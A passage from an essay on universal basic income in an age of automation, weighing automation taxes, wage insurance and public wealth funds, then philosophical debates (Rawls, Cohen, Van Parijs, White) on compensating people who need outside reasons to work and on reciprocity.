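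A profits tax would work much like profit-sharing if the government paid out whatever the tax brought in, rather than a fixed sum, because workers would in effect hold a share of every firm's profits. By the paper's algebra, automation should then fall a little, as it does when workers own shares. A UBI funded that way, or a public fund that owned half of every firm, should have the same effect. In this example, though, none of these would change the figure by much more than a percentage point.

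The result depends more on its assumptions than on the arithmetic. One assumption is that displaced workers do not fully recover their old pay. If they did, no demand would be lost, and if they moved to better jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research showing that displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses, which makes incomplete recovery plausible. They also assume at first that owners spend none of their profits in the market. If owners spent half there, each firm would automate about 43 percent, still far above 10 percent.

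The third assumption is that firms always sell everything they make, so lost demand lowers prices. I find no such easy answer to this one in the model. Anyone who keeps an income can buy more with it when prices fall, but the model leaves this out because it adds up incomes in money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that this understates the benefit when AI also raises output. The omission weakens their claim that both workers and owners end up worse off.

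The model covers a single market and a single period, and it is presented as a warning about a vulnerability, not as evidence that a crisis is under way. In practice, an automation tax would require officials to measure how many tasks each firm had automated, and firms might move the work abroad to avoid it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see UBI as a complement to the tax, since it would raise living standards while the tax dealt with incentives. They warn against reading their result as a judgment on every kind of UBI. Korinek and Juelfs would disagree more deeply. They want machines to take over work as long as everyone shares the proceeds, so a tax that keeps people in jobs a machine could do would waste those people's time.

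### Insuring the people who lose their jobs

A UBI is an unusual kind of insurance, though arguments for it often use that word, because it pays the same before a loss as after it. In the village with the 500 grant and the 25 percent tax, the worker who lost a job paying 2,000 ended the month with 500, so the scheme absorbed only a quarter of the loss. The grant had not changed, but the worker no longer owed 500 in tax. Any UBI funded by a flat tax on earnings also covers a share of each lost wage equal to the tax rate.

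Wage insurance directs money to workers whose wages have fallen. If the displaced villager finds a job that pays 1,000 and the insurance pays half the difference from the old wage, the top-up is 500. A tax of under 5 percent on the village's income would cover it, and the villager would end up with roughly 1,450. Under the UBI, the villager would end up with 1,250 and the tax rate would be five times as high. But the neighbour who never had a job would get 500 from the UBI and nothing from the insurance.

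A UBI can also lose its funding when people most need it. In Switzerland, campaigners wanted to pay every adult 2,500 francs a month. The government estimated that this would cost about 208 billion francs a year, with about 128 billion coming from deductions from people's earnings. Swiss voters rejected the plan in 2016 for many reasons, but it would also have been poor protection against automation, because it would have lost more than half its funding if machines had taken the jobs. A UBI paid for by a fund or a tax on profits would avoid this problem, which comes from taxing wages rather than from paying everyone.

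OpenAI's April document includes a targeted scheme alongside the wealth fund. Unemployment pay and wage insurance would rise automatically when measures of displacement crossed preset thresholds, and fall back once conditions settled. This resembles Anthropic's framework, but OpenAI's version would require measuring displacement by AI directly, and it is hard to tell which layoffs AI caused.

In the layoff model, wage insurance slightly raises automation, from 46 to 48 percent, because displaced workers keep more of their spending power and each layoff loses a firm fewer sales. It still reduces the harm to workers, whose income falls to about 81 instead of 63. The gap between the automation rate firms choose and the rate that would be best for them jointly also halves, from 36 percentage points to 18. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas worry, however, that generous payments may weaken people's reasons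 to retrain.

Supporters of UBI reply that targeted help is poorly suited to a permanent change. Wage insurance does not help people who cannot find a new job or who have never had one. If it lasted for decades, it would pay a former programmer more than a former cleaner only because the programmer once earned more. Its low cost also depends on few people needing it. The case for wage insurance is strong while displaced people can still find other work, but it weakens as that work disappears.

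### Waiting for the collapse

Ryan Bourne, an economist at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would not create any of these programs yet. Responding to Musk's call for a universal high income in *Debatable*, Bourne (2026) called it fruitless to debate an entitlement America cannot afford "to solve a labor-market apocalypse we haven't yet seen". He accepts that AI is displacing some tasks and that entry-level hiring has suffered in some industries. But unemployment was still low, and early research by Anthropic had found no rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI. He estimates that paying every American 1,000 dollars a month would have a gross cost of 3.7 trillion dollars a year, half the federal budget.

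Bourne expects people to move into new jobs as machines take over old ones. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, made a similar case in an essay that Fortune (2026) covered in May. The essay cited John Maynard Keynes's failed prediction, made almost a century ago, that automation would bring a fifteen-hour working week. Korinek and Juelfs's reply that the new jobs might not pay enough to live on applies to both arguments.

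Forecasts cannot settle this. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Tawil finds that predictions of job loss diverge sharply because they depend on many uncertain things, including how fast firms adopt AI and how well workers adapt. Many people still think governments need to plan in the next few years.

Whether to wait depends on the remedy. Bourne has a strong case against starting with a large UBI, because introducing it too early would raise taxes unnecessarily and governments find it hard to withdraw a payment that everyone receives. His argument is weaker against a small grant that grows only if labour's share of income falls, or against benefits that rise only when a threshold is crossed, since these cost little if he is right. For a wealth fund, waiting may be worse than acting early. A government can start a grant in any year it can raise the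 money, but a stake acquired after the companies have grown captures none of that growth, and by then the owners will have more to lose and more money to spend on resisting.

### Who decides what to automate

Unlike Bourne, who thinks a UBI would do too much, Ava Liu, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard Law School, thinks it would change too little. In *Beyond Redistribution*, she accepts that a UBI would help displaced workers and reduce inequality, but objects that it treats automation as something that simply happens rather than something managers choose. Amazon's managers decide which warehouse tasks to automate, and their priorities include cutting costs and controlling workers. Shops brought in self-checkout to save on wages by having customers do the work. If the state pays the people who lose from such decisions, managers will keep making them, and can do so more aggressively because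 someone else deals with the consequences.

That last step does not follow from the layoff model, where a UBI does not change any firm's reasons to automate. Firms in the model care about the people they lay off only as customers. Liu's mechanism therefore has to be political. Voters and unions may resist automation less if they know that displaced workers will get a cheque. This seems plausible, but she offers no evidence for it.

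She wants stronger unions, industry-wide bargaining, more employee ownership, new rules on who owns data, and industrial policy favouring technology that makes workers more productive. Some of these would run into the problem Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe. A union that wins severance pay from one firm protects that firm's workers, but it cannot make the firm take into account the sales its rivals lose. Industry-wide bargaining has a better chance of doing so, if it binds every firm.

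Defenders of UBI such as Widerquist would answer that an unconditional income does shift power to workers, because a worker who can afford to quit can refuse bad terms. But once a machine can do the job, quitting puts no pressure on the employer, and neither does a strike. A shareholder's vote still counts whether or not anyone needs the shareholder's labour.

Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block company decisions it thought harmed Americans, whereas OpenAI's proposal concentrates on distributing returns. But the president would nominate the commission from names Congress supplied, so citizens would hold this power only indirectly. The dividend could also conflict with the commission's power. If every household's yearly payment depended on AI companies' profits, a commission that slowed automation to protect some people's jobs would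 cut everyone's dividend, including that of the people it meant to protect.

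## The case that nobody should lose out for needing outside reasons to work

Arguments for supporting people replaced by machines usually appeal to need. In *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, Nieswandt (2020) objects that such arguments leave the ordinary view of merit unchanged. On that view, the owners of the machines would still be entitled to everything the machines earn, and everyone else would live on a transfer because they could not work, as many welfare claimants do now. Means tests would disappear, but only because nearly everyone would qualify for support.

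Another argument is based on fairness. Some people work hard only when somebody pays them, expects it of them or checks on them. If they end up worse off than people who need no such push, that is bad luck, and according to some theories of justice, society owes them something for it.

### The argument in five steps

Nobody seems to have published this argument as a whole. Its parts come from the American philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* appeared in 1971, and from luck egalitarians, who think it unjust for some people to be worse off than others through factors they did not choose. Put together, the parts run as follows:

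1. People differ in how much they do when nobody pays them, supervises them or thinks better of them for it.
2. Nobody chose to be made that way, any more than they chose their talent.
3. It is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through something they did not choose.
4. When paid work shrinks, the people who relied on its outside reasons lose the most.
5. So society should prevent their loss or make it good.

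Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) comes closest to making this case in *The many faces of laziness*. He argues that laziness sometimes gives a person a claim to compensation, although many luck egalitarians use lazy people as their standard example of those with no such claim. He discusses laziness in general, not the disappearance of paid work.

The argument has a gap between its third and fourth steps. Luck egalitarians compare people with one another, not with their own pasts. A surgeon whose income falls from 20,000 a month to the national average has lost a lot but is not worse off than most people. So for the argument to work, people who relied on outside reasons must end up worse off than people who can motivate themselves, as well as losing more. That may not be true if "worse off" means only "poorer".

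### Why effort might be a matter of luck

Rawls compared birth to two lotteries, one for social position and one for natural gifts, and held that nobody deserves what they draw in either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* explains. He extended this idea to effort, in passages that Richard Arneson quotes in *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*. Rawls wrote that even "the willingness to make an effort, to try" depends on a happy family and social background, and that how hard people try also depends partly on their natural gifts and the alternatives they have. On this account, a person with fewer alternatives will try less through no fault of their own.

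Rawls thought industrious people could justly end up with more than idle people. Under his difference principle, inequalities are just if they make the worst-off people as well off as possible, so a society may pay more for hard work when that work benefits those at the bottom. If machines did the work instead, this reason for unequal pay would weaken. Rawls also proposed counting leisure among the goods to be distributed fairly, so someone who chose not to work would already have a larger share of it.

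The luck egalitarians went further. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, wrote that the purpose of equality is to eliminate "involuntary disadvantage", meaning disadvantage that does not reflect the sufferer's own choices. He imagines a man whose legs are paralysed, so he needs a wheelchair. The man can move his arms better than most people can, but afterwards they hurt badly, and only an expensive medicine stops the pain. Cohen expects any egalitarian to supply both the wheelchair and the medicine, even though the man has no difficulty moving his arms, because moving them hurts him more than it hurts other people.

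Someone who finds all the available work dreary is in a similar position to the man with painful arms. Such a person can keep accounts as accurately as a colleague who enjoys the work, but finds each hour of it more unpleasant.

Cohen applies the same reasoning to tastes. Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul hates fishing, through no choice of his own, and loves photography, which he cannot afford. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, much as towns subsidise leisure centres. He would not subsidise Louis, because Louis deliberately taught himself to need vintage claret and plovers' eggs.

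Louis is an example from Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher whose theory Cohen was criticising. Dworkin wanted to compensate people for shortfalls in their money, health and abilities, but not for having expensive tastes. He made an exception for cravings that a person "wishes he did not have" because they get in the way of the life that person wants. Cohen thought this was the wrong test. Paul wishes photography cost less, but he doesn't wish to stop loving it. And some people with a craving never reflect on it enough to wish it gone, which seems a poor reason to refuse them help.

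The disagreement between Dworkin and Cohen matters for people who need outside reasons to work. Suppose one woman cannot start anything without a deadline and hates this about herself, while another cheerfully says she would never work without pay. Dworkin's exception would cover only the first woman, because the second is content with her motives. Cohen would ask whether each woman could have avoided being that way or could change now.

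Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, comes closest to saying what society owes people who need outside reasons to work. He pictures each young adult's possible lives as a tree that branches at every decision. Two people have equal opportunities if the best paths through their trees promise the same satisfaction, the second-best paths do too, and so on. But people with identical trees may differ in how much strength of character they have to stay on a path. Unless they are responsible for that difference, Arneson requires the person with less of it to have better options, by exactly enough to offset the weakness. For someone who cannot keep going alone, that could mean more paths that include a wage or a supervisor.

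Arneson also distinguishes two claims that people confuse when they say we are responsible for our preferences. One is that our preferences come entirely from factors within our control, which is always false, and the other is that we can change them now with some difficulty, which is often true. He argues that the second claim is compatible with compensating people for preferences that are hard to satisfy, at least until they could become as satisfied as everyone else by taking reasonable steps to adapt.

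### Three ways of losing out

People who say that society should not penalise anyone for needing outside reasons to work may have quite different losses in mind. One is income, since a person who works only for pay earns nothing once there is no pay. Cash can replace that income, and a UBI would provide it regardless of why the person stopped working.

Cash does less for someone who has lost the parts of a job that motivated him, such as a start time, a supervisor, colleagues who notice an absence and the prospect of promotion. Money from others can replace his wage but not the effect of earning it. Korinek and Juelfs expect that some people would go on working for the structure, purpose and meaning a job provides, and they conjecture that in the long run society should find other ways to supply these. A sports club or an evening class might be enough for many people. Someone whom interest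 alone doesn't motivate would need something with outside reasons built in, such as a job guarantee or a UBI supplement for finishing a course or getting good at a sport. How much people lose besides pay, and whether organised activity can replace it, are empirical questions.

The remaining loss is blame, and the conditions that governments attach to benefits because of it. Nieswandt points out that people who live on capital income also live off other people's work, yet the public tends to admire them, while it tolerates benefits only for those with no other option. A man who inherited shares can spend the day in bed without explaining himself to anyone, but a claimant who does so may lose his benefit. Making the benefit unconditional removes the interviews and the threat of losing the money, though the neighbours may still disapprove.

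These remedies can conflict. A government could give people structure by requiring every claimant to turn up somewhere each morning, but that would impose the kind of condition that an unconditional benefit removes. A paid activity avoids this conflict only if people can refuse it and keep their basic income.

### Three people with the same talent

Three people in the invented village have the same talent, and each could earn 20 an hour. Ines does 60 hours of paid work a month, enough for her rent, and spends another 140 hours painting pictures she never sells. Owen works 200 hours a month and would not work at all without the money. Tess works 60 hours and does little with the rest of her time. Then machines take over all the paid work, and the village taxes the machines' owner to give everyone a UBI of 2,000 a month.

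| | Ines | Owen | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income before | 1,200 | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| Monthly income after | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hours of work or painting before | 200 | 200 | 60 |
| Hours of work or painting after | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Owen's income has halved, but he now has as much money as the other two. If income were all that mattered, a luck egalitarian would have no objection. Restoring his 4,000 would even be hard to defend, since he earned it for 200 hours of work that nobody now needs from him.

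Owen has a better complaint about how his days go. Ines spends 200 hours a month on something she loves, while he has 200 empty hours, and neither chose their temperament. The 2,000 a month is enough for Ines to live a full life but not for Owen, much as Fred's budget covers fishing but not Paul's photography. On Cohen's view, this gives Owen a claim that more cash may not satisfy.

Suppose the village offers anyone 5 an hour to restore an old canal. Owen signs up for 200 hours a month and earns 1,000. Ines might object that she works just as long for nothing, so the village is penalising her for not needing outside reasons to work. Owen could answer that the canal job is open to her too, and that she already has what he gets from it. His answer relies on counting enjoyment as well as money. Dworkin would be more likely to side with Ines, unless Owen wished he didn't need outside reasons.

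Cohen also argues that if a person could not have avoided a disadvantage but could now overcome it, society should pay for the effort to overcome it rather than compensate them indefinitely, unless overcoming it would cost more. Suppose 3,000 spent on classes would give Owen an interest he could pursue alone. Three months on the canal would cost the same, so the village should offer the classes first. It would owe him a permanent place on the canal only if nothing of that kind worked.

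If the village required people to attend a job club for 40 hours a month to receive the UBI, Ines would lose that time for painting. Owen might be glad that someone expected him. Tess, who finds it hardest to turn up anywhere, would probably stop going and lose her income. Owen and Tess both need outside reasons, but the condition would help him and harm her, and removing it would protect her without helping him.

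It is harder to say whether Tess has a claim to anything beyond the UBI. She may not be worse off. Arneson describes a talented, charming person who steadily prefers leisure to money and lives well on a low income, and he thinks it a mistake to count such a person among the badly off. The same applies to Tess if she enjoys her empty afternoons. If her life is going badly, the reason she does so little affects what others owe her, so Lippert-Rasmussen's distinctions between kinds of laziness become relevant.

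A person who needs outside reasons to work may simply have a strong preference for free time, and so work less than others think she should. Lippert-Rasmussen calls this work laziness and compares it to an expensive taste, since a person who hates work needs more money than others to live equally well. Dworkin would not compensate her for it. Cohen's later writing suggests that he would, if she identified with the preference and nobody could reasonably hold her responsible for it. Whether she counts as lazy also depends on how much work is considered proper, which may change with social norms. If machines did all the work in her village, she might no longer count as lazy.

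Or Tess may believe that she ought to do more but struggle every time she tries to start. Lippert-Rasmussen calls this conative laziness, and some people who have it still force themselves to work every day. He argues that if justice is about how well people's lives go, society may owe these people more than it owes the naturally energetic, because constant self-discipline makes their lives worse. If Owen had needed to drag himself through his 200 hours, he would have had a claim even before the machines arrived. Lippert-Rasmussen suspects that at least some of those who struggle and fail also have a claim, because people have little direct control over their level of energy.

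If Tess puts off doing what she herself thinks best, most luck egalitarians would expect her to bear the consequences. But Lippert-Rasmussen cites Arneson's point that genes and upbringing make sensible choices easier for some people than for others, which reduces her responsibility. He adds that workaholics who ruin their own lives are in the same position, so Tess's irrationality counts against her here, rather than her laziness.

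Finally, she may have persuaded herself that no employer would want her, because believing it spares her the effort of applying. Her claim is then weaker the more control she has over the self-deception. From the outside, she would look just like someone with good grounds for the belief.

### If nobody chose their character, is anyone responsible?

If Owen has a claim because he did not choose his temperament, the same reasoning could excuse everything he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states the principle behind this worry, which is that if the causes of something are a matter of luck, so is the thing itself. A man's reckless driving has a chain of causes that goes back to before he was born, so by this principle he is not responsible for it, and nobody is responsible for anything.

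Most philosophers think that if everything is luck, luck egalitarianism becomes plain equality of outcome, with the painter, the wage-earner and the compulsive gambler all entitled to the same. Needing outside reasons to work would then make no difference to what anyone is owed. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick made a related objection to Rawls, arguing that a theory meant to protect the dignity of autonomous people should be wary of denying that they are responsible for their actions. Cohen thinks Nozick misread Rawls, who wrote that circumstances influence effort, not that they wholly determine it.

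A luck egalitarian can reply by separating what people want from what they do about it. Cohen writes that a person of sound mind always chooses which career to pursue, within limits, but "does not always choose what career to prefer". Owen did not choose to be bored by everything unpaid. If he turns down the canal and gambles away his grant, that is at least partly his choice. Cohen treats choice as a matter of degree. For example, the more a person knew about the consequences, the less cause they have to complain. He admits that his theory may still leave political philosophy facing the problem of free will, but he calls this "just tough luck" and sees no reason in it to abandon the theory.

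Other philosophers reject the principle about causes. They hold that people are responsible for what they do if they act through ordinary deliberation that responds to reasons, whatever caused them to deliberate as they did. Owen responds to reasons, since he works when someone pays him. He could still have a complaint, because people who deliberate equally well may face very different options, and the inequalities that follow can be unjust. Carl Knight goes further, arguing in *The Metaphysical Case for Luck Egalitarianism* that luck egalitarianism has a better account of responsibility than plain equality of outcome, and one that is no harder to put into practice.

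These replies keep a role for responsibility, but they weaken the conclusion. A luck egalitarian who relies on them can say only that nobody should lose out to the extent that they cannot help needing outside reasons to work. That extent is uncertain for adults but easier to judge for children. A Stanford guide to equality of opportunity gives the example of children who would rather play than work hard at school. They do not seem responsible for that choice, at least up to a certain age. But some adults' working habits begin in childhood, and nobody can say exactly when a person becomes responsible for a habit. How much people can change their motivation later in life is an empirical question.

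### When effort depends on talent

The example of Ines, Owen and Tess avoids another difficulty by giving them equal talent. In real life, people with more talent may try harder because trying pays them better, and then nobody can say how much of a person's effort is their own doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows the problem with four people. At first, it treats talent as pure luck and effort as pure choice:

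| Talent | Effort | What the market pays | One way to remove luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 10 | 17.5 |
| High | High | 30 | 22.5 |
| Low | High | 20 | 22.5 |
| High | Low | 20 | 17.5 |

The total stays at 80, but people who make the same effort now receive the same amount. Paying 15 for low effort and 25 for high effort would also remove luck in this sense.

Now suppose that the low-talent, low-effort person would have worked hard with more talent, and that the high-talent, high-effort person would have slacked with less. The 5-point gap between them would then reflect a difference in effort that came entirely from talent. One response is to reward actual effort and ignore what people would have done, but then rewards depend on luck again. Another is to reward each person's average effort across both levels of talent. The person who works hard whatever their talent would then receive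 the most, the one who never works hard would receive the least, and the other two would fall in between. But the two people who actually worked hard would receive different amounts for the same effort, because one of them would have slacked with less talent.

The economist John Roemer tried to solve this in practice by dividing society into types, groups of people in similar circumstances, and confining comparisons to what people can control. A cleaner's daughter who works harder than most cleaners' daughters would get credit for it, even if she does less than the average lawyer's son. Jenkins argues in *Effort as Responsibility* that Roemer's comparisons within and between types fail to measure responsible action. Motivation is a particular problem for Roemer's method. If officials left it out of the definition of a type, Owen and Tess would belong to the same type, and Tess would get no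 allowance for her temperament. If they included it, they would compare Tess only with people who were equally hard to motivate, and almost any difference in effort could define another type.

Rawls took this difficulty as a reason to give up on rewarding effort for its own sake. Arneson reads him as claiming only that public institutions could never reliably find out who is deserving, not that nobody deserves anything. Cohen replies that not knowing how much reward effort deserves hardly justifies giving none, rather than something between nothing and the full amount. The same reasoning counts against full compensation. Not knowing how much of Tess's idleness she could have helped is no better reason to compensate her fully than to give her no compensation at all. The uncertainty favours a compromise, in which everyone gets an income to live on and those who work keep part of what they earn.

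### Compensation as an insult

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to luck egalitarianism in her 1999 article *What is the Point of Equality?* She asks whether academic defences of equality could embarrass egalitarians any more if they "had been secretly penned by conservatives". According to TheCollector's *Elizabeth Anderson*, she argues that a theory of equality should express equal respect for all citizens, but luck egalitarianism requires people who claim help, such as disabled people, to present themselves as inferior to others.

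Compensation for motivation looks especially vulnerable to this objection. To claim extra money, Tess would have to convince an official that she can't make herself do things, and the state would then confirm this in writing. She might reasonably prefer to be thought lazy, since that at least implies she could do better. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff worries about "shameful revelations" of this kind, in which people must admit to the state, and so to themselves, that they have no talent. Unlike Anderson, he thinks compensating people for bad luck is part of justice, but he wants respect to limit it.

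Luck egalitarians can accept that limit. Cohen defends equality only as far as other values allow, and he jokes about a visit from the Ministry of Equality to ask whether anyone is unusually happy today. They can also argue that the humiliation is itself a disadvantage for people who have already been unlucky, so their own theory gives them a reason not to ask. The best reply, though, is to choose remedies that don't require people to explain why they need help. Tess gets a UBI without an interview, and Owen can join the canal project without proving that he is unable to paint, just as nobody has to prove an involuntary dislike of fishing before using a subsidised darkroom. But a scheme that never asks for reasons cannot give more to the people with the strongest claims, and it will sometimes help people who could easily have managed without it.

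Anderson would replace compensation for luck with a guarantee that everyone can take part in civil society and politics as an equal. Her critics object that this is too narrow. If two policies both secured that equal standing, but one also improved the lives of the worst-off while the other improved the lives of the best-off, her principle would give no reason to prefer the first. They also doubt that it is fair to make other people pay repeatedly to restore a high level of functioning to someone who keeps making foolish choices.

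Anderson's concern for respect does not lead her to favour a UBI either. Lippert-Rasmussen quotes her complaint that an unconditional income would treat able-bodied surfers who do nothing useful as generously as disabled people and those who look after dependants. She thinks it would indulge the lazy at the expense of others who need help. Her objection does not depend on the cause of the surfers' laziness, so showing that they never chose their temperament would not answer it.

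## The case that people who can contribute should

Anderson's surfers come from a remark by Rawls, and philosophers have used them ever since to stand for people who could work but would rather live on a basic income. The objection is that paying such people is unfair. Under the principle of reciprocity, those who share in the benefits of social cooperation should contribute to it if they can, so an able-bodied surfer living on a basic income takes advantage of everyone who works, even in a country that could easily afford to support him. *Basic Income* (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues, 2013) reprints most of the main texts in this dispute, nearly all of which assume an economy that still needs plenty of workers.

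### The surfers off Malibu

In 1971 Hawaii made newcomers wait a year before they could claim welfare, to keep out "welfare hippies" who came for the beaches. "There must be no parasites in paradise," said Senator Wadsworth Yee. Rawls reached a similar conclusion in 1988 for a different reason. His difference principle favours the worst-off, so a man who surfs all day and has no income seemed to qualify for help. Rawls avoided this result by counting leisure as a benefit. If the standard working day is eight hours, a worker has sixteen hours of leisure and the surfer has twenty-four. Rawls treated the extra eight hours as equal in value to everything the worst-off workers receive, so the surfer already has his share and must support himself. Rawls added that society must make sure fruitful work is generally available.

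The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster wrote that most workers would see a universal grant as "a recipe for the exploitation of the industrious by the lazy", and that they would be right. Robert van der Veen, who had proposed such a grant with the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, replied that much of this resentment rests on the fear that everyone might stop working. A government would set the grant at a level the economy could sustain, and few people would want to live on so little. This addresses the fear but not Elster's objection, because he thought it unfair to live off other people's work even if everyone were free to do so.

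The British political theorist Stuart White worked out the objection most fully. He asks people to contribute equal effort, measured in hours of useful work, with allowances for how intense the work is and for any handicap that limits what a person can do. By this standard, a cleaner who works thirty hours a week has done her share as fully as a surgeon who does the same. Requiring people to put in as much as they take out would punish anyone born with little talent. When a society guarantees everyone a minimum income, each person who can work owes a minimum of work in return. White calls this baseline reciprocity, and he thinks someone who takes the income and refuses the work exploits those who do it.

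White's principle is less hostile to people who need outside reasons to work than it may seem. Owen, who worked only for the money, met his obligation as fully as any enthusiast. Tess is a harder case, but if starting any task is a severe struggle for her, White's allowance for handicaps could arguably reduce what she owes. White objects to people who could contribute without great difficulty and choose not to. Luck egalitarians reply that these people never chose their temperament, but this is only a partial defence, since most people can act against their temperament to some extent.

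### Crazy and Lazy

Van Parijs answered Rawls in 1991 with an article called *Why Surfers Should Be Fed*. He argues that surfers should be fed because they own something, not because they secretly contribute or because laziness is an affliction. He compares two characters with the same talent, Crazy, who wants a high income and works hard for it, and Lazy, who prefers free time. Van Parijs thinks justice should give people, above all those who have least, the means to live however they wish. He calls this real freedom.

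His argument starts with land, which nobody made, so Crazy and Lazy should begin with equal plots and be free to trade them. Suppose each plot would rent for 300 a year. Lazy has no use for his, so Crazy farms both. She owes 600 for using all the land, minus 300 for her own share of its value, so she pays 300. Lazy receives that 300 without working, as rent on his own land rather than a gift from Crazy.

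Van Parijs then extends this to inherited wealth, because nobody living earned what earlier generations left behind. But he put the total value of inheritances and gifts in rich countries at 10 to 15 percent of national income, so even a government that took all of it could give each person only 10 to 15 percent of average income. In practice it would collect much less, since people would save less if they could not pass anything on.

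He gets the rest of the money from jobs. Many employers pay more than they need to, because well-paid staff work harder to keep their jobs or because replacing them is expensive. More people want these jobs than can have them, so anyone who gets one holds a scarce asset, much like a plot of land.

Suppose four jobs each pay 2,000 a month in a village where five people could do them equally well, and employers could fill all four at 1,500. Each job then carries a surplus of 500, which Van Parijs calls an employment rent. A tax that collected all four surpluses would raise 2,000, or 400 for each of the five villagers. The four workers would end up with 1,900 each, and the fifth villager would have 400 as a share in the village's jobs. Since no government could auction every job to discover its rent, Van Parijs would settle for taxing wages at the rate that raises the most money.

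This does not depend on high unemployment. A country with work for everyone may still have large employment rents, if many people in bad jobs would gladly do better ones for less than the current holders earn. According to Van Parijs, the people with more than their fair share are those with attractive jobs, including himself and most of his readers.

Van Parijs holds people responsible for their tastes. He would not pay more to someone whose tastes are harder to satisfy, and he has no extra sympathy for Crazy if she is unhappy with what she has left. Lazy gets the grant because it is his share, whatever the cause of his laziness. Van Parijs's argument therefore protects people with little motivation without anyone having to examine their motivation, but it offers nothing more to someone like Owen, who has the grant and finds his days empty.

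### Selling a share you never wanted

White accepts part of this. Natural resources existed before anyone cooperated, so people may receive an equal share of their value without owing much in return. He says the same of wealth left by earlier generations. If five people arrive on an island and find machines whose makers are all dead, one of them can take a fifth of the machines' value and do nothing without taking advantage of anyone. But jobs exist only because people cooperate. They matter because they give people access to what others produce, so White thinks that a share in them carries a duty to contribute. Van Parijs himself says that without the jobs, the grant would range from "the pathetically low to the frankly negligible". The dispute about the surfers is therefore mainly about taxing wages.

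The British philosopher Brian Barry attacked this part of the argument. He argued that employment rents reflect the good fortune of people who have desirable jobs, at the expense of others who are just as qualified and would like to have them. On his view, it is hard to see why a person who never intended to take a job should share in the proceeds. In the village with four jobs, Barry's reasoning would give the fifth villager a claim if she had applied and failed, but not if she had never intended to take a job.

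The Dutch philosopher Gijs van Donselaar went further and argued that equal shares can themselves create exploitation. He imagines four identical plots of land, each needing one day of work. Lazy wants to farm one plot and Crazy wants to farm three, so there is exactly enough land for both. Suppose each plot yields 100 yams and rents for 40 yams where renting is allowed.

| Arrangement | Lazy gets | Crazy gets |
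|---|---|---|
| Each farms the plots they want | 100 | 300 |
| Two plots each, no renting | 100 | 200 |
| Two plots each, renting allowed | 140 | 260 |

When each has two plots, both gain if Crazy rents one from Lazy, but she is paying for a plot he would never have used. She would be better off without him, with 300 yams, while he would be worse off without her, with only 100. Van Donselaar calls this relationship parasitic. It can arise even where land is plentiful. If there were eight plots, and Lazy wanted one and Crazy five, an equal division would make her rent a plot from him while two others lay idle.

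He also argues that the grant Van Parijs proposes differs from the one his argument can justify. If Crazy wanted only two of the four plots, an equal division would give her enough, so nobody would pay rent and Lazy's share would be worth nothing. A government could still tax her yams and sustain a grant for Lazy, but a country's ability to afford a payment every year does not show that the money belongs to the recipients.

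Van Parijs would reply that shares should not depend on what people happen to want. Lazy might have wanted to work harder, and giving him one plot would leave him less free to change his mind. Van Donselaar thinks this is the mistake, because it entitles people to charge for options they will never use. But some people want little because they have learned to expect little. If Tess has stopped looking for work because she believes nobody would hire her, van Donselaar's rule, which gives people only what they would use, treats her discouragement as a preference. Officials would find it hard to tell her apart from someone who prefers the beach. Barry and van Donselaar have a better account of who deserves the money in principle, but a universal payment does not require anyone to make that judgment.

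### Who else lives without working

Widerquist thinks the critics apply their principle to the wrong people. In a 1999 essay that he and colleagues later reprinted, he traces the rule that those who don't work shall not eat from the New Testament to the English colony at Jamestown and the Soviet constitution. He argues that in a modern market economy, the rule binds only people without property. If reciprocity forbids surfers from living on other people's work, it should also forbid landlords and heirs from doing so.

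Widerquist considers four ways to treat everyone alike. The state could confiscate all property that lets its owners live without working, but that would damage the economy. It could give everyone land to live on, but land is expensive and few city dwellers could farm it. It could make everyone who lives on property do forty hours of community service a week, but most people would find that draconian. Or it could pay everyone an unconditional income, so that anyone could refuse work. He chooses this last option. White's supporters could instead tax idle heirs heavily and still expect everyone to contribute. Widerquist shows that the present duty to work is unequal, which is a reason to change it but not necessarily to abolish it.

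Widerquist's deeper argument concerns the freedom to refuse an employer. A homeless person in Manhattan in 2000 could not legally build a hut or light a fire, while someone on the same spot in 1500 could build a cabin and fish in the Hudson. Widerquist wants a basic income large enough to make up for that loss. He does not need Van Parijs's theory of jobs, because he bases the amount on what people have lost, not on what a tax on land or jobs would raise. But the person in 1500 still had to fish. The homeless person has lost the right to work for himself, and an income that requires no work gives him more than that. Widerquist answers that before industrialisation, people in some places, such as Hawaii, lived with little toil and could surf all day if they liked.

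He also doubts that workers as a group would lose. Low-paid workers gained in the village with the 500 grant, and they might gain more if some of the people competing for their jobs stopped working and employers had to raise wages. The high earners who pay for the grant could quit and live on it themselves, whereas many people on the grant could not get a high earner's job. That last point would not persuade Elster, who objected to the free ride even when it was open to all. The effect on wages also disappears if employers can fill the vacancies with machines.

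The critics agree that some workers have no duty to contribute. Jenkins (2014), in *The Value of Effort*, describes the conditions that White thinks a society must meet before it may demand a contribution. These conditions, which White calls the civic minimum, include a secure minimum standard of living, freedom from discrimination and a chance of meaningful work. Where they are missing, the duty shrinks, and in extreme cases disappears.

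Boncheva, in *Why Surfers Should Not Matter*, uses these conditions to argue for an unconditional income. She borrows White's example of people who can find only badly paid jobs with poor conditions because they never had access to decent schools or training. If their benefits depend on taking such a job, they have to accept whatever an employer offers, and their position gets worse. Boncheva adds that Anderson, though scornful of surfers, has elsewhere opposed cutting off all benefits to people who refuse to work. Boncheva's argument is strongest as a case for remedying present injustice. It would be much weaker in a society that had met White's conditions, though no country clearly has.

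### If machines do most of the work

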